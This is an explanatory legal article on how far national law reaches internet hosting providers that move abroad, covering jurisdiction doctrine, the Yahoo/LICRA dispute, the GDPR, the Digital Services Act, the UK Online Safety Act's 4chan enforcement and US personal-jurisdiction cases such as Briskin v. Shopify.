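# Can an internet or AI company escape a country's law by moving abroad?

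## How a country's law can reach a company abroad

Many countries apply their internet laws to services that operate from abroad, usually because those services have users in the country. This affects hosting providers most. They are services that store material their users supply, such as web hosting firms, social networks and small discussion forums. If a hosting provider moves its company and its servers out of a country but keeps its users there, that country's law usually still binds it on paper. Whether anyone can make the company obey is a separate question. To distinguish the two, lawyers divide a state's authority over people and events, called jurisdiction, into three powers.

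The *Restatement (Fourth)*, a summary of US foreign relations law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, divides a state's jurisdiction into three powers. The power to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction) is a state's authority to declare that its law applies to some person or conduct. The power to judge (adjudicative jurisdiction) is a court's authority to hear a case against a particular defendant. The power to enforce (enforcement jurisdiction) is a state's authority to compel obedience by seizing assets, arresting people or blocking services. Ryngaert (2021) explains in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* that the powers are separated because different rules apply to each. A parliament can pass a law about people abroad from home, but collecting a fine from them means going to where they or their money are, and another state is in charge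 there.

### From the Lotus case to the effects doctrine

The classic authority on how far a country's law reaches abroad is a shipping case. In 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish vessel on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it.

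In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey. The judges held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory unless a treaty or custom permits it. But on its own territory, it may pass laws and hold trials about events abroad unless a rule prohibits it. For example, a warship that came upon a collision at sea could not send an officer aboard the foreign ship to investigate, but that did not mean the courts at home could never try the case.

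The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case. One dissenter, Loder, objected in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* to the idea that a state may do anything that treaty or custom does not forbid. Lawyers now generally require somewhat more of a state than the Lotus majority did. Under the *Restatement (Fourth)*, a state may make rules only where it has a "genuine connection" with the thing it regulates. It is unclear how strong the connection must be. Ryngaert's example of a doubtful one is a dollar payment between two places outside the United States that merely passes through an American bank.

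A country's law most commonly applies to what people do in its territory. Under this territorial principle, a Texan who drives in London must obey British speed limits. The effects doctrine goes further. Under the *Restatement*, as quoted in H2O's *Chua Han Mow v. United States*, a state may also make rules for conduct abroad that has "a substantial effect within its territory". If foreign manufacturers meet abroad and agree to raise the prices they charge British shops, Britain may forbid the agreement because British customers pay more, even though none of the manufacturers has set foot in Britain.

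In *Hartford Fire* (1993), the US Supreme Court applied this reasoning to London reinsurers, firms that sell insurance to insurers. The reinsurers had jointly refused to sell certain kinds of cover to American companies. The Court applied American antitrust law to them even though British competition rules already governed them. The United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) links the spread of laws that reach abroad to growth in cross-border travel and in the number of multinational companies, among other things.

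The Institute's third *Restatement* (1987) said that international law bars a state from regulating foreign conduct when doing so would be unreasonable, given the interests of other states. The fourth (2018) treats reasonableness only as a principle for interpreting American statutes, because its drafters found too little state practice to support a rule of international law. Ryngaert shares their doubts but argues that general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality still call for some restraint. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), the EU's Court of Justice declined to weigh foreign interests against EU competition law. A state that can show real effects at home therefore has wide freedom to make rules for companies abroad.

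### Where a service touches the world

An internet service has many connections that a state can use to reach it. Its operator, the company or person who runs the service and is legally responsible for it, is registered in one country, while its staff may work in another and its servers may be in a third. Its users may be anywhere. Advertisers pay from their own offices to reach those users, and the money is held in bank accounts or by payment firms. The domain name depends on a registry, the organisation that keeps the list of names under an ending such as .uk or .com. In principle, these seven connections could each be in a different country.

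A connecting factor is the fact that makes a law apply to a company. Some laws apply because the company has an establishment in the country, which is a stable presence, such as an office or subsidiary, through which it actually does business. Others apply because the company has users there. A company that moves abroad can close its office quickly, but its users stay behind, so a law based on users is harder to escape.

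A company's connections to a country also differ in what they allow the state to do. Having users there gives the state a good reason to regulate the company, but a court cannot collect the company's fine from its users. Enforcement is much easier when the company has money or staff in the country.

### Yahoo and LICRA

A dispute that began in Paris in 2000 involved all three powers. Yahoo was a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and servers in California. People offered Nazi objects for sale on the auction pages of yahoo.com. According to *Computer-related specific acts*, an entry in a United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime case database, Article R645-1 of the French penal code makes it an offence to wear or exhibit Nazi uniforms, insignia or emblems in public. Yahoo's French subsidiary had its own site, which followed French law, but anyone in France could click through from there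 to yahoo.com.

LICRA, a French league against racism and antisemitism, and UEJF, a French union of Jewish students, objected. LICRA wrote to Yahoo in April 2000 and gave it eight days to stop. It sued after five days, according to *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* (2006), a later ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States.

On 22 May 2000 Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to make it impossible for people in France to reach the Nazi auctions, or any other pages on yahoo.com that defended Nazism or denied its crimes. He set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay or each violation. Yahoo replied that the Paris court had no power over it. It argued that its services were for Americans, that its servers were in America, and that the First Amendment, the US constitutional guarantee of free speech, would prevent anyone from enforcing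 the order there. It also said it could not fully comply because it had no technical means of telling which visitors were French.

Gomez put the technical question to three experts, who started from the IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. The French association of access providers told them that about 21% of connections came through providers whose addresses could not be recognised as French. Its members served 87% of the people who went online from home. Since 79% of 87% is 69%, the experts estimated that about 70% of users in France could be recognised as French from their addresses. Many of the rest used international providers. An AOL customer in France, for instance, appeared to be in Virginia. Others used sites that disguised their address.

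Two of the experts, Ben Laurie and François Wallon, proposed that Yahoo ask visitors whose location was unclear to declare their nationality, which they thought would raise the success rate to nearly 90%. The third, Vinton Cerf, whom The New York Times described as an early architect of the internet, objected that people could lie, that many would find the question intrusive, and that many refused or deleted cookies, the small files that would store their answer. At the hearing, however, Cerf accepted the estimate of 70%. The experts had also noticed that Yahoo was already showing advertisements in French to visitors from France, which weakened Yahoo's case.

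In the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), dated 20 November, Gomez rejected both of Yahoo's defences. He accepted that the auction site was mainly for Americans, as its currency and delivery terms suggested, but thought that Nazi objects might interest buyers anywhere. He found that displaying them in France broke the penal code and harmed the two associations there, and that the French advertisements showed Yahoo knew it was addressing people in France. On these facts he held that French law applied and that he could judge the case. (Courts elsewhere use more elaborate tests of whether a service targets people in a country or is merely reachable from it.) On the First Amendment, he answered that the difficulty of enforcing a judgment in the United States was no reason for a French court to decline to give one. He gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe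 100,000 francs (about €15,000) a day.

Instead of appealing, Yahoo sued LICRA and UEJF in California on 21 December 2000, asking for a declaration that the French orders had no force in the United States. The district court agreed with Yahoo in 2001, on First Amendment grounds. The associations appealed. This time the dispute was over whether a court in California had the power to judge two French associations whose only contacts with the state were a letter, the delivery of court papers and the French orders they had won against a Californian company.

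Three appeal judges said no in August 2004, by a majority. Judge Warren Ferguson wrote for that majority, as Pinsent Masons' *Yahoo Nazi auctions case to be reheard* reports, that Yahoo could not enjoy a worldwide audience and expect protection from the costs of having one. The Ninth Circuit then reheard the case with eleven judges, who divided three ways in January 2006:

| Judges | Could the California court judge the associations? | Was the dispute ready for decision? | Vote |
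|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Keep the case |
| 3 | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| 3 | No | Did not dismiss on this ground | Dismiss |

Yahoo thus lost by six votes to five, although no single reason for dismissal had majority support. The eight judges who found jurisdiction relied mainly on the fact that the French orders required Yahoo to change its servers in California, under threat of a penalty. Three of the eight still voted to dismiss, because they thought it was too early to decide when only the French court could say whether Yahoo was still in breach. They also stressed that Gomez had ordered restrictions only for users in France, and wrote that Yahoo would have had a much easier case if he had ordered it to block Americans as well. LICRA asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. The Court refused on 30 May 2006, according to UNODC's *Yahoo Inc v UEJF and LICRA*, and the free-speech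 question remained open.

The judges were less divided on enforcement. All eight who found jurisdiction thought it extremely unlikely that anyone could collect a French penalty in the United States. They relied on the general rule that American courts do not enforce foreign fines and penalties, not on free speech. The associations' lawyer told the judges that the associations would keep the right to enforce the orders "in France" if Yahoo resumed its earlier conduct. In nearly five years, they had never asked the French court for a penalty.

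Early in 2001 Yahoo banned auctions of items that promote or glorify hateful groups, and it insisted that a French court's orders had nothing to do with the change. Some items stayed on sale, including a copy of *Mein Kampf* and stamps and coins with swastikas. The timing gives some reason to doubt Yahoo's explanation, but nobody proved it false. Yahoo had a subsidiary in Paris, so it had reasons to avoid a long fight with a French court, whatever judges in California decided.

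### The early dispute over territorial law

Gomez gave his ruling while American law professors were arguing about whether national law could govern the internet at all. Johnson and Post (1996) had argued in *Law And Borders* that it could not. Law based on territory assumes that a government controls what happens within its borders, that an act's effects fall mostly nearby, that the people affected have the best claim to make the rules, and that travellers know from crossing a border that they have come under new ones. They argued that all four assumptions fail online, where a website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than one in Belgium does, and a website's owner may not know where its readers are.

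Johnson and Post cited Minnesota, whose attorney general claimed the right to regulate gambling sites elsewhere because residents could open them. By that reasoning, they wrote, Singapore or Iraq could regulate American companies, and every website would fall under every country's law at once. They also expected local barriers to fail, because a determined user could appear to connect from another place. They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place with its own rules, to which governments should defer unless vital local interests were at stake.

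In 1998 Goldsmith replied in *Against Cyberanarchy* that the internet was not as new as claimed. People in one country had long done harm in another by post and telephone, and several states could often claim the right to regulate the same act. This had happened to the London reinsurers. Goldsmith did not deny that the overlap was untidy, but thought it was unavoidable when separate countries trade with each other.

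Goldsmith thought the fear of having to obey every country's laws at once was exaggerated, because a law matters only as far as a state can enforce it. If Tobago passed a statute that claimed to bind the whole world, hardly anyone would need to worry about it. A state can enforce its law against people who are present or own assets on its territory, people whose home courts will enforce its judgments, and people it can extradite. Extradition is seldom available, because treaties normally require that the act be a crime in both countries.

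Both sides could cite the case of CompuServe, an American online service with an office, staff and servers in Germany. In December 1995 the Bavarian justice ministry threatened to prosecute it over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not block the groups for Germans alone, so it blocked them for all its customers. German law had thus limited what people in other countries could read, much as Johnson and Post feared. Goldsmith pointed out that CompuServe then gave its German customers filtering software and began looking for a way to filter the groups only in Germany. As such tools became cheaper, Goldsmith expected, websites would become more like newspapers, whose publishers can choose where to sell them.

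Two years later, the experts in Paris roughly confirmed Goldsmith's point, though even their better method would have missed one in ten French visitors. Lawmakers have also largely followed Goldsmith. By February 2026, the policy newsletter Digital Watch (2026) was calling the idea of cyberspace as a separate world a myth.

Yet Goldsmith's reassurance also explains why a company might move. If a law is only as strong as its enforcement, an operator with no people or property in a country has much less to fear from it. Goldsmith accepted that operators could relocate for this reason, at some cost. But he argued that a state could still act within its borders, by penalising local users or making local access providers block the service. These measures would not stop everyone, but making the service harder to reach would still reduce its use.

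### An example company

A hypothetical hosting provider began in London and has moved its company, staff and servers to the United States. It still has 1 million monthly users in the UK and £300,000 in a UK bank account. Its worldwide revenue is £20 million a year, including £2 million from the UK. Complying with UK law would cost it £500,000 a year, which is 25% of its UK revenue but only 2.5% of its worldwide revenue.

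A million users would normally give the UK a genuine connection to the service, so the move has barely weakened Britain's power to make rules for it, but it has greatly reduced Britain's power to enforce them. The bank account is the only asset a British court can certainly reach, and it holds about as much as seven months of compliance would cost. The company could write that money off once, but the £2 million is harder to give up because it comes in every year and depends on British users still being able to open the site.

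## What ties a foreign service to European and British law

A law's scope clause, which sets out whom the law covers, determines whether it binds the hosting provider in that example. The clause determines what fact triggers the law and whether the company needs an office in the country. Four sets of rules matter most to a hosting provider with users in Europe or Britain. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), of which Britain keeps its own version, governs the use of personal data. The EU's Digital Services Act sets rules for how online services deal with illegal material, and a separate EU regulation covers terrorist material. The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to protect people in Britain from illegal and harmful content. All four can bind a company that has no office in the territory they cover.

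### Personal data

The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data, which means doing almost anything with information about an identifiable person, even storing it. Article 3, *Territorial scope*, sets three main tests, and the GDPR covers processing that meets any one of them.

Under the establishment test, the GDPR applies to processing "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. If a company in Dublin keeps its customer records on a server in Texas, the GDPR covers those records, including those of customers in Brazil.

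The offering and monitoring tests apply to companies with no establishment in the EU. The offering test covers processing connected with goods or services that a company offers to people in the EU, including free services funded by advertising. The monitoring test covers companies that watch what people do while they are in the EU, for example by tracking them from one website to the next. According to Thomas Helbing's *Territorial Scope (Article 3 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, both tests depend on where a person is at the time, not nationality or home, so they can protect an American tourist in Rome but not an Italian on holiday in New York.

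The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted its final guidelines on Article 3 of the GDPR in November 2019. The Board applies the article to each activity, not to the company as a whole. For example, a shoe shop in Ohio that sells to French customers must follow the GDPR when it handles their orders, but not when it pays its staff in Ohio. Having an employee in the EU is not enough by itself to bring a company under the GDPR, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB adopts final version of guidelines on territorial scope of the GDPR*. Mondaq's *EDPB Adopts Final Guidelines On GDPR ExtraTerritoriality* reports that a company outside the EU is covered only if it targets people there intentionally. A shop that delivers only within America is therefore not covered just because a French reader stumbles on its website.

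Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) has the same tests, with "the United Kingdom" in place of "the Union". A service with users in both places therefore has to follow two versions of the same law, under different regulators.

### A substantial connection to the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to intermediary services, which carry or store other people's material, including internet access providers and all hosting providers. The Act covers any intermediary that offers its services to people or companies in the EU, wherever the intermediary is established. It has applied to all of them since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online.

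A provider counts as offering a service in the EU only if people there can use the service and the provider has a "substantial connection" to the EU. An establishment in the EU is enough for such a connection. Without one, a provider still has a substantial connection if it has a significant number of users in one or more member states, relative to their population, or if it targets its activities at a member state.

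The Act compares the number of users with a country's population but does not set a percentage, so the same number of users can matter more in a small country than in a large one. A hundred thousand users are nearly a fifth of Malta's population but about 0.1% of Germany's.

The Act's preamble lists some signs that a service targets a country. They include using the country's language or currency, taking orders from it, using its domain ending, putting an app in its national app store, advertising there and offering customer service in its language. The preamble adds that a website does not have a substantial connection to the EU merely because people there can open it.

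A Canadian forum about ice fishing, written in English and with a few dozen readers in Finland, is probably outside the Act. If the owner adds a Finnish version, charges for membership in euros and sells advertising to shops in Helsinki, the forum is probably inside it, even though the business still operates entirely from Canada. Most real cases fall between these two, and courts have had to work out how much each sign should count.

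### Removal within an hour

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) allows an authority in any member state to order a hosting provider to remove terrorist content, or disable access to it in all member states, within one hour of receiving the order. A provider in California could keep the material online for Americans as long as nobody in the EU could open it.

The one-hour deadline is hard on a small company in another time zone, since nine in the morning in Berlin is midnight in California. The authority must tell a provider about the procedure at least 12 hours before sending its first order, except in an emergency. Later orders need no such notice. If a provider cannot comply for technical or operational reasons beyond its control, it must tell the authority without undue delay, and the hour does not start until the problem is resolved.

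The regulation applies to fewer types of company than the Digital Services Act does. It covers hosting providers only if they make users' material available to the public at those users' direct request, as social networks and video-sharing sites do. It does not cover email, private messaging, domain name registries, payment firms or companies that only supply cloud infrastructure to other services.

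Its territorial test is almost the same. The provider must have a substantial connection to one or more member states, through an establishment, a significant number of users or targeting. But the European Parliament and Council did not tie the number of users to population in this regulation, as they did a year later in the Digital Services Act. A foreign site with 80,000 German users might therefore have a significant number for terrorist content but not for the Digital Services Act, where they would count as only 0.1% of the population. The preamble also acknowledges that hosting providers have no general duty to keep a physical presence in the EU. (Those without an establishment there must appoint a legal representative instead.)

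### How common such clauses are

These laws are typical of recent EU legislation. In *Where EU digital law stops*, Schrepel (2026) read the scope provisions of 34 EU digital acts and extracted 273 rules that include companies, exclude them, assign them to a member state or extend the law beyond the EU's borders. The largest group is 72 exclusions, which cover such things as national security, research, very small companies and purely personal use. Another 36 rules decide which member state is in charge of a company that the law already covers.

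Schrepel found eight connecting factors in these rules. Establishment in the EU is still the most common, used in 52 rules. The others include placing a product on the EU market, providing a service there, having users there, targeting people there and connecting to European infrastructure. Only the AI Act can apply because someone uses an AI system's output in the EU.

Counting rules makes establishment look more important than it is, because a single act, such as the GDPR, can have separate rules for companies with and without an office. Counting acts is more informative. Of the 34 acts, 20 reach companies that have no establishment in the EU. None of the five acts adopted between 2000 and 2015 does, so the share among the other 29 is 69%.

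Five acts are a small sample, and the starting date affects the result. The Data Protection Directive of 1995, which the GDPR replaced, already covered some foreign companies that used equipment in a member state. Still, the change since 2016 is too large to be due to the sample.

The figure of twenty does not measure how easily each act applies. Schrepel writes that the Digital Services Act covers a social network with no EU office "the moment it has recipients in the Union", but the Act also requires a substantial connection to the Union. That requirement may decide whether the Act applies to a small network, though it hardly matters for a large one.

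### Links with the United Kingdom

The British law has no establishment test. Section 4 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* covers search engines and user-to-user services, meaning services on which people can come across what other users post. Unless an exemption applies, the Act covers such a service if it has "links with the United Kingdom", which it has if it meets any of three conditions:

- It has a significant number of UK users.
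- UK users are one of its target markets, or the only one.
- People in the UK can use it, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that content on it poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

The Act therefore seems not to cover a company headquartered in London whose users are all in Brazil, but it may cover a forum that one person runs from Ohio.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has applied these conditions to 4chan, an American discussion board. Ofcom's *Provisional Decision* (2025) defines a "significant" number as one that is material given the nature and context of the service, even if it is not large. 4chan claimed on its site that it had more than 20 million visitors a month, 7% of them British, which would be about 1.4 million people. Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, put the monthly British figure at 265,000 to 360,000. Ofcom did not have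 to choose between these figures, because it considered a number in the hundreds of thousands significant in itself.

Ofcom took 4chan's advertising page as evidence that the site was targeting the British market. There, 4chan had told potential advertisers that 7% of its audience was British, the largest share after the American one. Other signs Ofcom looks for include a UK domain name, a British contact address, content tailored to British users, and revenue from them or from advertising to them.

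4chan objected that Ofcom had no power over an American company with no presence or operations in the UK. Ofcom rejected this in its final decision in October 2025 and again treated 7% as significant, according to the law firm Katten's *Lessons Learnt from Ofcom's First Enforcement of the Online Safety Act*. This is the regulator's reading of the statute, not a court's. But none of the three conditions mentions an office, so it would be hard to argue from the text that the company needs one.

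The condition about harm has no minimum number of users. A forum with thirty British members could meet it if the posts encouraged people to injure themselves. This goes further than the two EU laws on illegal and terrorist content, which normally require a significant number of users or some targeting. Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* explains that the condition does not apply to sites that publish their own pornography, which come under the Act only if they have enough UK users or target the UK.

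The Act also exempts services that offer only email or text messages, services where users can comment only on the provider's own articles or products, and companies' internal tools. Its duties fall on the "provider", defined as whoever controls who can use the service, so a firm that only rents server space to a forum would not normally be responsible for it under the Act. The duties cover only the service's design, operation and use in the UK. As RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) points out, a platform need not restrict what people in other countries see.

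Even so, the Act applies to many foreign companies. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, cites the government's impact assessment, which estimated that 100,000 service providers worldwide would be in scope. About 25,000 of them were British, so about three-quarters were foreign. Ofcom also thinks that most of the services are overseas. It expects the total to be significantly higher than 100,000, but doesn't consider an exact count feasible.

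### How many users are significant?

Many of these operators cannot easily tell whether the Act covers them, because Parliament did not define a "significant number". Smith lists unclear scope among the critics' main complaints. He also points out that people should be able to predict with reasonable certainty what a law requires of them, which is a basic principle of the rule of law and of the European Convention on Human Rights.

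The 4chan decision gives a small site little guidance. Suppose a hobby forum in Canada has 2,000 monthly users, of whom 140 are in Britain. That is 7%, the same share as 4chan's, but 140 is far below the hundreds of thousands of users that Ofcom thought enough on their own. If the share matters, the forum may be covered. If the absolute number matters, it probably is not. The owner would also have to know where visitors are, because the Act counts people in the UK as UK users whether or not they have registered.

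Ofcom decides case by case whether a service has a significant number of UK users. Its guidance asks each provider to be ready to explain how it reached its own answer, particularly if it concludes that its UK users are too few to count as significant. In November 2025 someone wrote to Ofcom on behalf of the website Tattle Life to ask about this. Ofcom replied the following month, in *Request for information* (2025), that it had no standard definition of the term and held no document setting out criteria for deciding whether a provider's explanation was adequate. It referred to its guidance and its decisions on 4chan and two other companies, and noted that a service can have links with the UK in other ways.

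Parliament could probably have set a minimum number of users for services that don't meet the condition about harm, with little added risk. A flexible test prevents a dangerous service from staying just below a threshold of, say, 50,000 users, but the condition about harm already covers dangerous services of any size. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) explains that every user-to-user service in scope has to assess the risk that users will come across illegal content. Ofcom says it will expect less of a small, low-risk service than of a large one. That would reduce the Canadian owner's work, but the owner still wouldn't know whether the duties applied.

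The EU laws leave some of the same doubt. An operator can at least compare its Irish users with the population of Ireland, but the Digital Services Act sets no percentage threshold. The safest course for a small site is to check for signs of targeting, which it can control, and to record how it estimated its user numbers.

### The example company after its move

The hosting provider that moved from London to the United States has no such difficulty. It has 1 million monthly users in the UK, well above the numbers that Ofcom accepted for 4chan, and £2 million a year in revenue from the country. Suppose that it runs a discussion site, and that it also has 250,000 monthly users in Ireland, nearly one in twenty of the people there, to whom it sells subscriptions in euros. The four sets of rules would apply to it as follows:

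| Law | What triggers it before the move | What triggers it after the move | Effect of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | London office | Service offered to people in the UK | Covers less of the company's data |
| Online Safety Act | UK users and target market | UK users and target market | None |
| EU GDPR | Service offered to people in Ireland | Service offered to people in Ireland | None |
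| Digital Services Act | Irish users and targeting | Irish users and targeting | None |
| Terrorist content regulation | Irish users and targeting | Irish users and targeting | None |

The three EU laws apply to the company as before, because London was already outside the EU. The Online Safety Act also still applies. The company could weaken the evidence that it targets Britain by giving up its British domain name and its prices in pounds, but it would still have a million users there, which is enough for the Act to apply without any targeting.

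The move changes only the result under the UK GDPR. While the company had its London office, that law covered all the personal data it processed in the context of the office's activities, including data about users in Texas or Brazil. After the move, it covers only people in the UK, and only where the company is offering them its service or monitoring their behaviour. (The bank account it left behind is unlikely to count as an establishment, since nobody does business from it.) For a company with many customers outside Britain, this could considerably reduce the work of complying, but the data of its million UK users remains covered.

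A company with few local users has more to gain from moving. If a firm in Dublin had only 2,000 users in the EU and targeted no member state, its office might be the only thing that brought it under the Digital Services Act. If it closed the office, the Act would probably no longer apply.

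## When having users in a country is enough for its courts

Some laws apply to a foreign service only if it targets the country. Judges developed tests for targeting before most of those laws existed, to decide whether they could hear claims against foreign traders. Courts in Europe, the United States and Canada agree that a country's courts do not gain power over a website merely because people there can open it, but they disagree about how much more is needed.

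### Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof

The leading European case joined two disputes over holidays. Peter Pammer, who lived in Austria, booked a voyage by freighter from Trieste to the Far East. A German agent's website had said the ship had a fitness room, an outdoor pool and a saloon. Pammer thought the ship did not match the description, refused to board and sued the German shipping company in Austria for the roughly €5,000 it had not refunded. Oliver Heller, who lived in Germany, found the Hotel Alpenhof in Austria through its website and booked rooms by email for the week around New Year 2008. He complained about the service and left without paying, and the hotel sued him in Austria, also for about €5,000.

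Under EU law, if a trader directed its business to a consumer's country, the consumer could sue the trader there, and the trader could sue the consumer only there. Pammer needed that rule to keep his case in Austria, and Heller needed it to make the hotel sue him in Germany.

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Peter Pammer v Reederei Karl Schlüter GmbH & Co KG* (2010), the judges held that the trader must have shown, before the contract, that it was willing to do business with consumers in the country concerned. A company that pays for newspaper advertisements abroad shows by its spending that it wants customers there. A website reaches every country at no extra cost, so putting one online proves little about whom the owner wants to serve. The judges listed signs that could supply the missing evidence:

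- naming the country as a place where the trader sells
- paying a search engine to bring in visitors from there
- letting customers use a language or currency that isn't the trader's own
- giving a telephone number with its international code
- using another country's domain ending, such as .de, or a neutral one, such as .com
- giving directions to the business from other countries
- mentioning customers from abroad, for example by publishing their reviews
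- selling something international by nature, such as some kinds of tourism

Naming the country and paying a search engine to reach people there clearly show that a company intends to do business there. The other signs are weaker, and a court may need several of them together. For instance, freighter voyages to Asia are international, but a German company might sell them only to Germans, so Pammer needed further evidence. The hotel's website seemed to show several of the signs, but the judges left it to the Austrian courts to check.

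Listing an email address, a postal address or a telephone number without an international code is not evidence that a trader wants customers from abroad, because local customers need those details too. Neither is using the trader's own language or currency. German on an Austrian hotel's website is not evidence that the hotel wants guests from Germany, but a page in Italian where guests can book is evidence that it wants guests from Italy.

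Some governments had argued that only interactive sites, where a customer can complete a purchase, should count as directed abroad. The judges did not find that distinction decisive, since a customer who sees an address on a plain page can write to it and place an order. SCL's *Web Sites and Jurisdiction* describes the result as a multi-factor targeting test rather than a test of interactivity.

### The same signs in data law

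The European Data Protection Board uses this list in its guidelines 3/2018 on the GDPR to decide whether a company outside the EU is offering goods or services to people there. The Board acknowledged that "offering" and "directing" are different legal concepts but thought the case law would help. It added other signs, including delivery to a member state and advertising campaigns aimed at an EU audience.

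One of its examples is a Turkish website that prints family photo albums. Customers can use the site in English, French, Dutch or German and pay in euros, and the company delivers only to France, Germany and the Benelux countries, so the GDPR applies. Another example is a university in Zurich that accepts online applications for a master's degree from anyone with enough German and English. It takes payment only in Swiss francs and does not advertise the degree at EU universities, so the GDPR does not apply to those applications, even if some come from Germany. But the university also advertises summer courses at German and Austrian universities, so the GDPR applies to those courses.

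The university presumably knows that some applicants live in the EU, since they upload their CVs and contact details, but the Board did not treat that knowledge as enough.

The GDPR's monitoring test, by contrast, does not expressly require a company to intend to target anyone. The Board still expects the company to have a purpose for collecting and reusing data about behaviour, and does not count all online data collection as monitoring. But it lists behavioural advertising and tracking people with cookies among the activities that could qualify. A free website funded by personalised advertising could therefore come under the GDPR without showing any of the signs from *Pammer*.

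### Minimum contacts and express aiming

Since *International Shoe* (1945), the Constitution's guarantee of due process has required an out-of-state defendant, including a foreign company, to have enough "minimum contacts" with a state for its courts to hear the case fairly. If a company is essentially at home in a state, usually because it is incorporated or has its headquarters there, the state's courts have general jurisdiction and can hear any claim against it. Courts in other states need specific jurisdiction, which covers only claims connected with the company's dealings in the state.

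The Ninth Circuit's *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025) sets out the test for specific jurisdiction in three steps:

1. The company must have purposefully directed its activities at the state or its residents, or purposefully taken advantage of doing business there.
2. The claim must arise out of those activities or relate to them.
3. Hearing the case must be reasonable.

The person suing has to establish the first two. The company can then try to show that a case there would be unreasonable, for example because of the burden of defending it or a conflict with another country's authority.

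For wrongs such as libel or invasion of privacy, courts often use *Calder v. Jones* (1984) to apply the first step. The *National Enquirer*, a Florida newspaper, had published a story about an actress who lived and worked in California, and the Supreme Court let her sue there. Based on that case, the Ninth Circuit requires an intentional act that is "expressly aimed" at the state and causes harm the defendant knows someone will suffer there. Companies that run websites mostly dispute the express aiming requirement, because what they publish is usually intentional.

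In 1997 a federal court in Pennsylvania offered a simpler method for websites in *Zippo*, a dispute between the maker of Zippo lighters and an internet news service with the same name. A site would give a court jurisdiction if a company used it to do business repeatedly with people in the state, but not if it only displayed information. For sites in between, a court would look at how interactive and how commercial they were.

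The scale made more sense when many websites did little more than display information. Once most sites let visitors open accounts, post comments or buy things, interactivity no longer set many of them apart. It had also never shown which state a site was aimed at. The Ninth Circuit quoted *Zippo* in 1997 but looked for "something more" than a page that anyone could open. By 2011 it treated interactivity as one of several factors, including the geographic reach of the company's commercial ambitions and whether it had singled out someone it knew lived in the state. In *Briskin*, both sides agreed that the internet needed no special test.

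What counted as "something more" was still unpredictable. In 2020 the court held that a pornography site called ePorner was not aimed at the United States, because the market for adult content was global and the site had no particular American focus. In 2022 it held that ThisAV.com, a video-hosting site based in Hong Kong, was aimed at the United States, because its operators had arranged for it to load faster there and had written its legal terms with American users in mind. A hosting provider that wanted to avoid American courts therefore had some reason not to speed up its site for American users.

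### Briskin v. Shopify

In June 2019 Brandon Briskin, who lived in California, bought sportswear from an online shop on a phone. The payment form appeared to belong to the shop, but it came from Shopify, a Canadian company that provides software for online merchants. According to Briskin, Shopify put tracking cookies on the phone, collected data about its location and Briskin's purchases, and used the data to build a profile that it shared with merchants. Briskin sued in California for invasion of privacy. The district court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and three appeal judges agreed in 2023.

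Eleven Ninth Circuit judges then reheard the appeal, and in April 2025 ten of them decided that the case could go ahead, though two of the ten wrote separately. Judge Kim Wardlaw's majority opinion relied on Shopify's concession that its technology allowed it to know the phone was in California when it installed the cookies, and on Briskin's allegation that Shopify made money from the data. Wardlaw compared this to tricking one's way into a Californian's home and copying personal files for profit, which would plainly let a California court hear the case.

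Shopify argued that it had not aimed at California, because it did the same thing everywhere and only 8% of its merchants were there. It accepted that people could sue it in New York, Delaware and Canada. The majority replied that, on Shopify's argument, a company could direct its business at all fifty states and avoid specific jurisdiction in each. They also cited a libel case against *Hustler* magazine, which the Supreme Court let a New Hampshire court hear because *Hustler* regularly sold a substantial number of copies there, even though the state accounted for less than 1% of its American circulation. The majority overruled the ePorner decision's requirement of "differential targeting", under which a company aims at a state only if it treats that state differently from others, but such treatment can still serve as evidence.

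Judge Consuelo Callahan, dissenting, called this a "traveling cookie rule" that creates jurisdiction wherever the plaintiff goes (Insurance Journal, 2025). The majority answered that Shopify had known where the phone was. That excludes a company that doesn't know where its users are. But Shopify could also have known if Briskin had taken the phone to Nevada, so the answer does little to limit the rule for a company whose software locates every device automatically.

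The US Chamber of Commerce warned that the rule would hurt firms that supply software in the background to customers around the world. *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (Goldman, 2025) also criticized it. *Briskin* binds federal courts in nine western states, but a company may fare better elsewhere. Other federal appeals courts have required a closer connection between a company's activities and the state, according to the law firm Cahill (2025).

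At least one court outside that region has reasoned similarly. Vermont sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it designed Instagram to addict teenagers. Meta replied that the state had not accused it of designing the app in Vermont or misleading anyone there, according to Insurance Journal's *US Supreme Court Denies Meta's Challenge to Vermont Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* (2026). Vermont's highest court let the case proceed in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Hits Setback as Vermont Court Says Addiction Case Can Go On* (2025) quotes the court's finding that Meta had purposefully entered "the Vermont social-media and advertising market".

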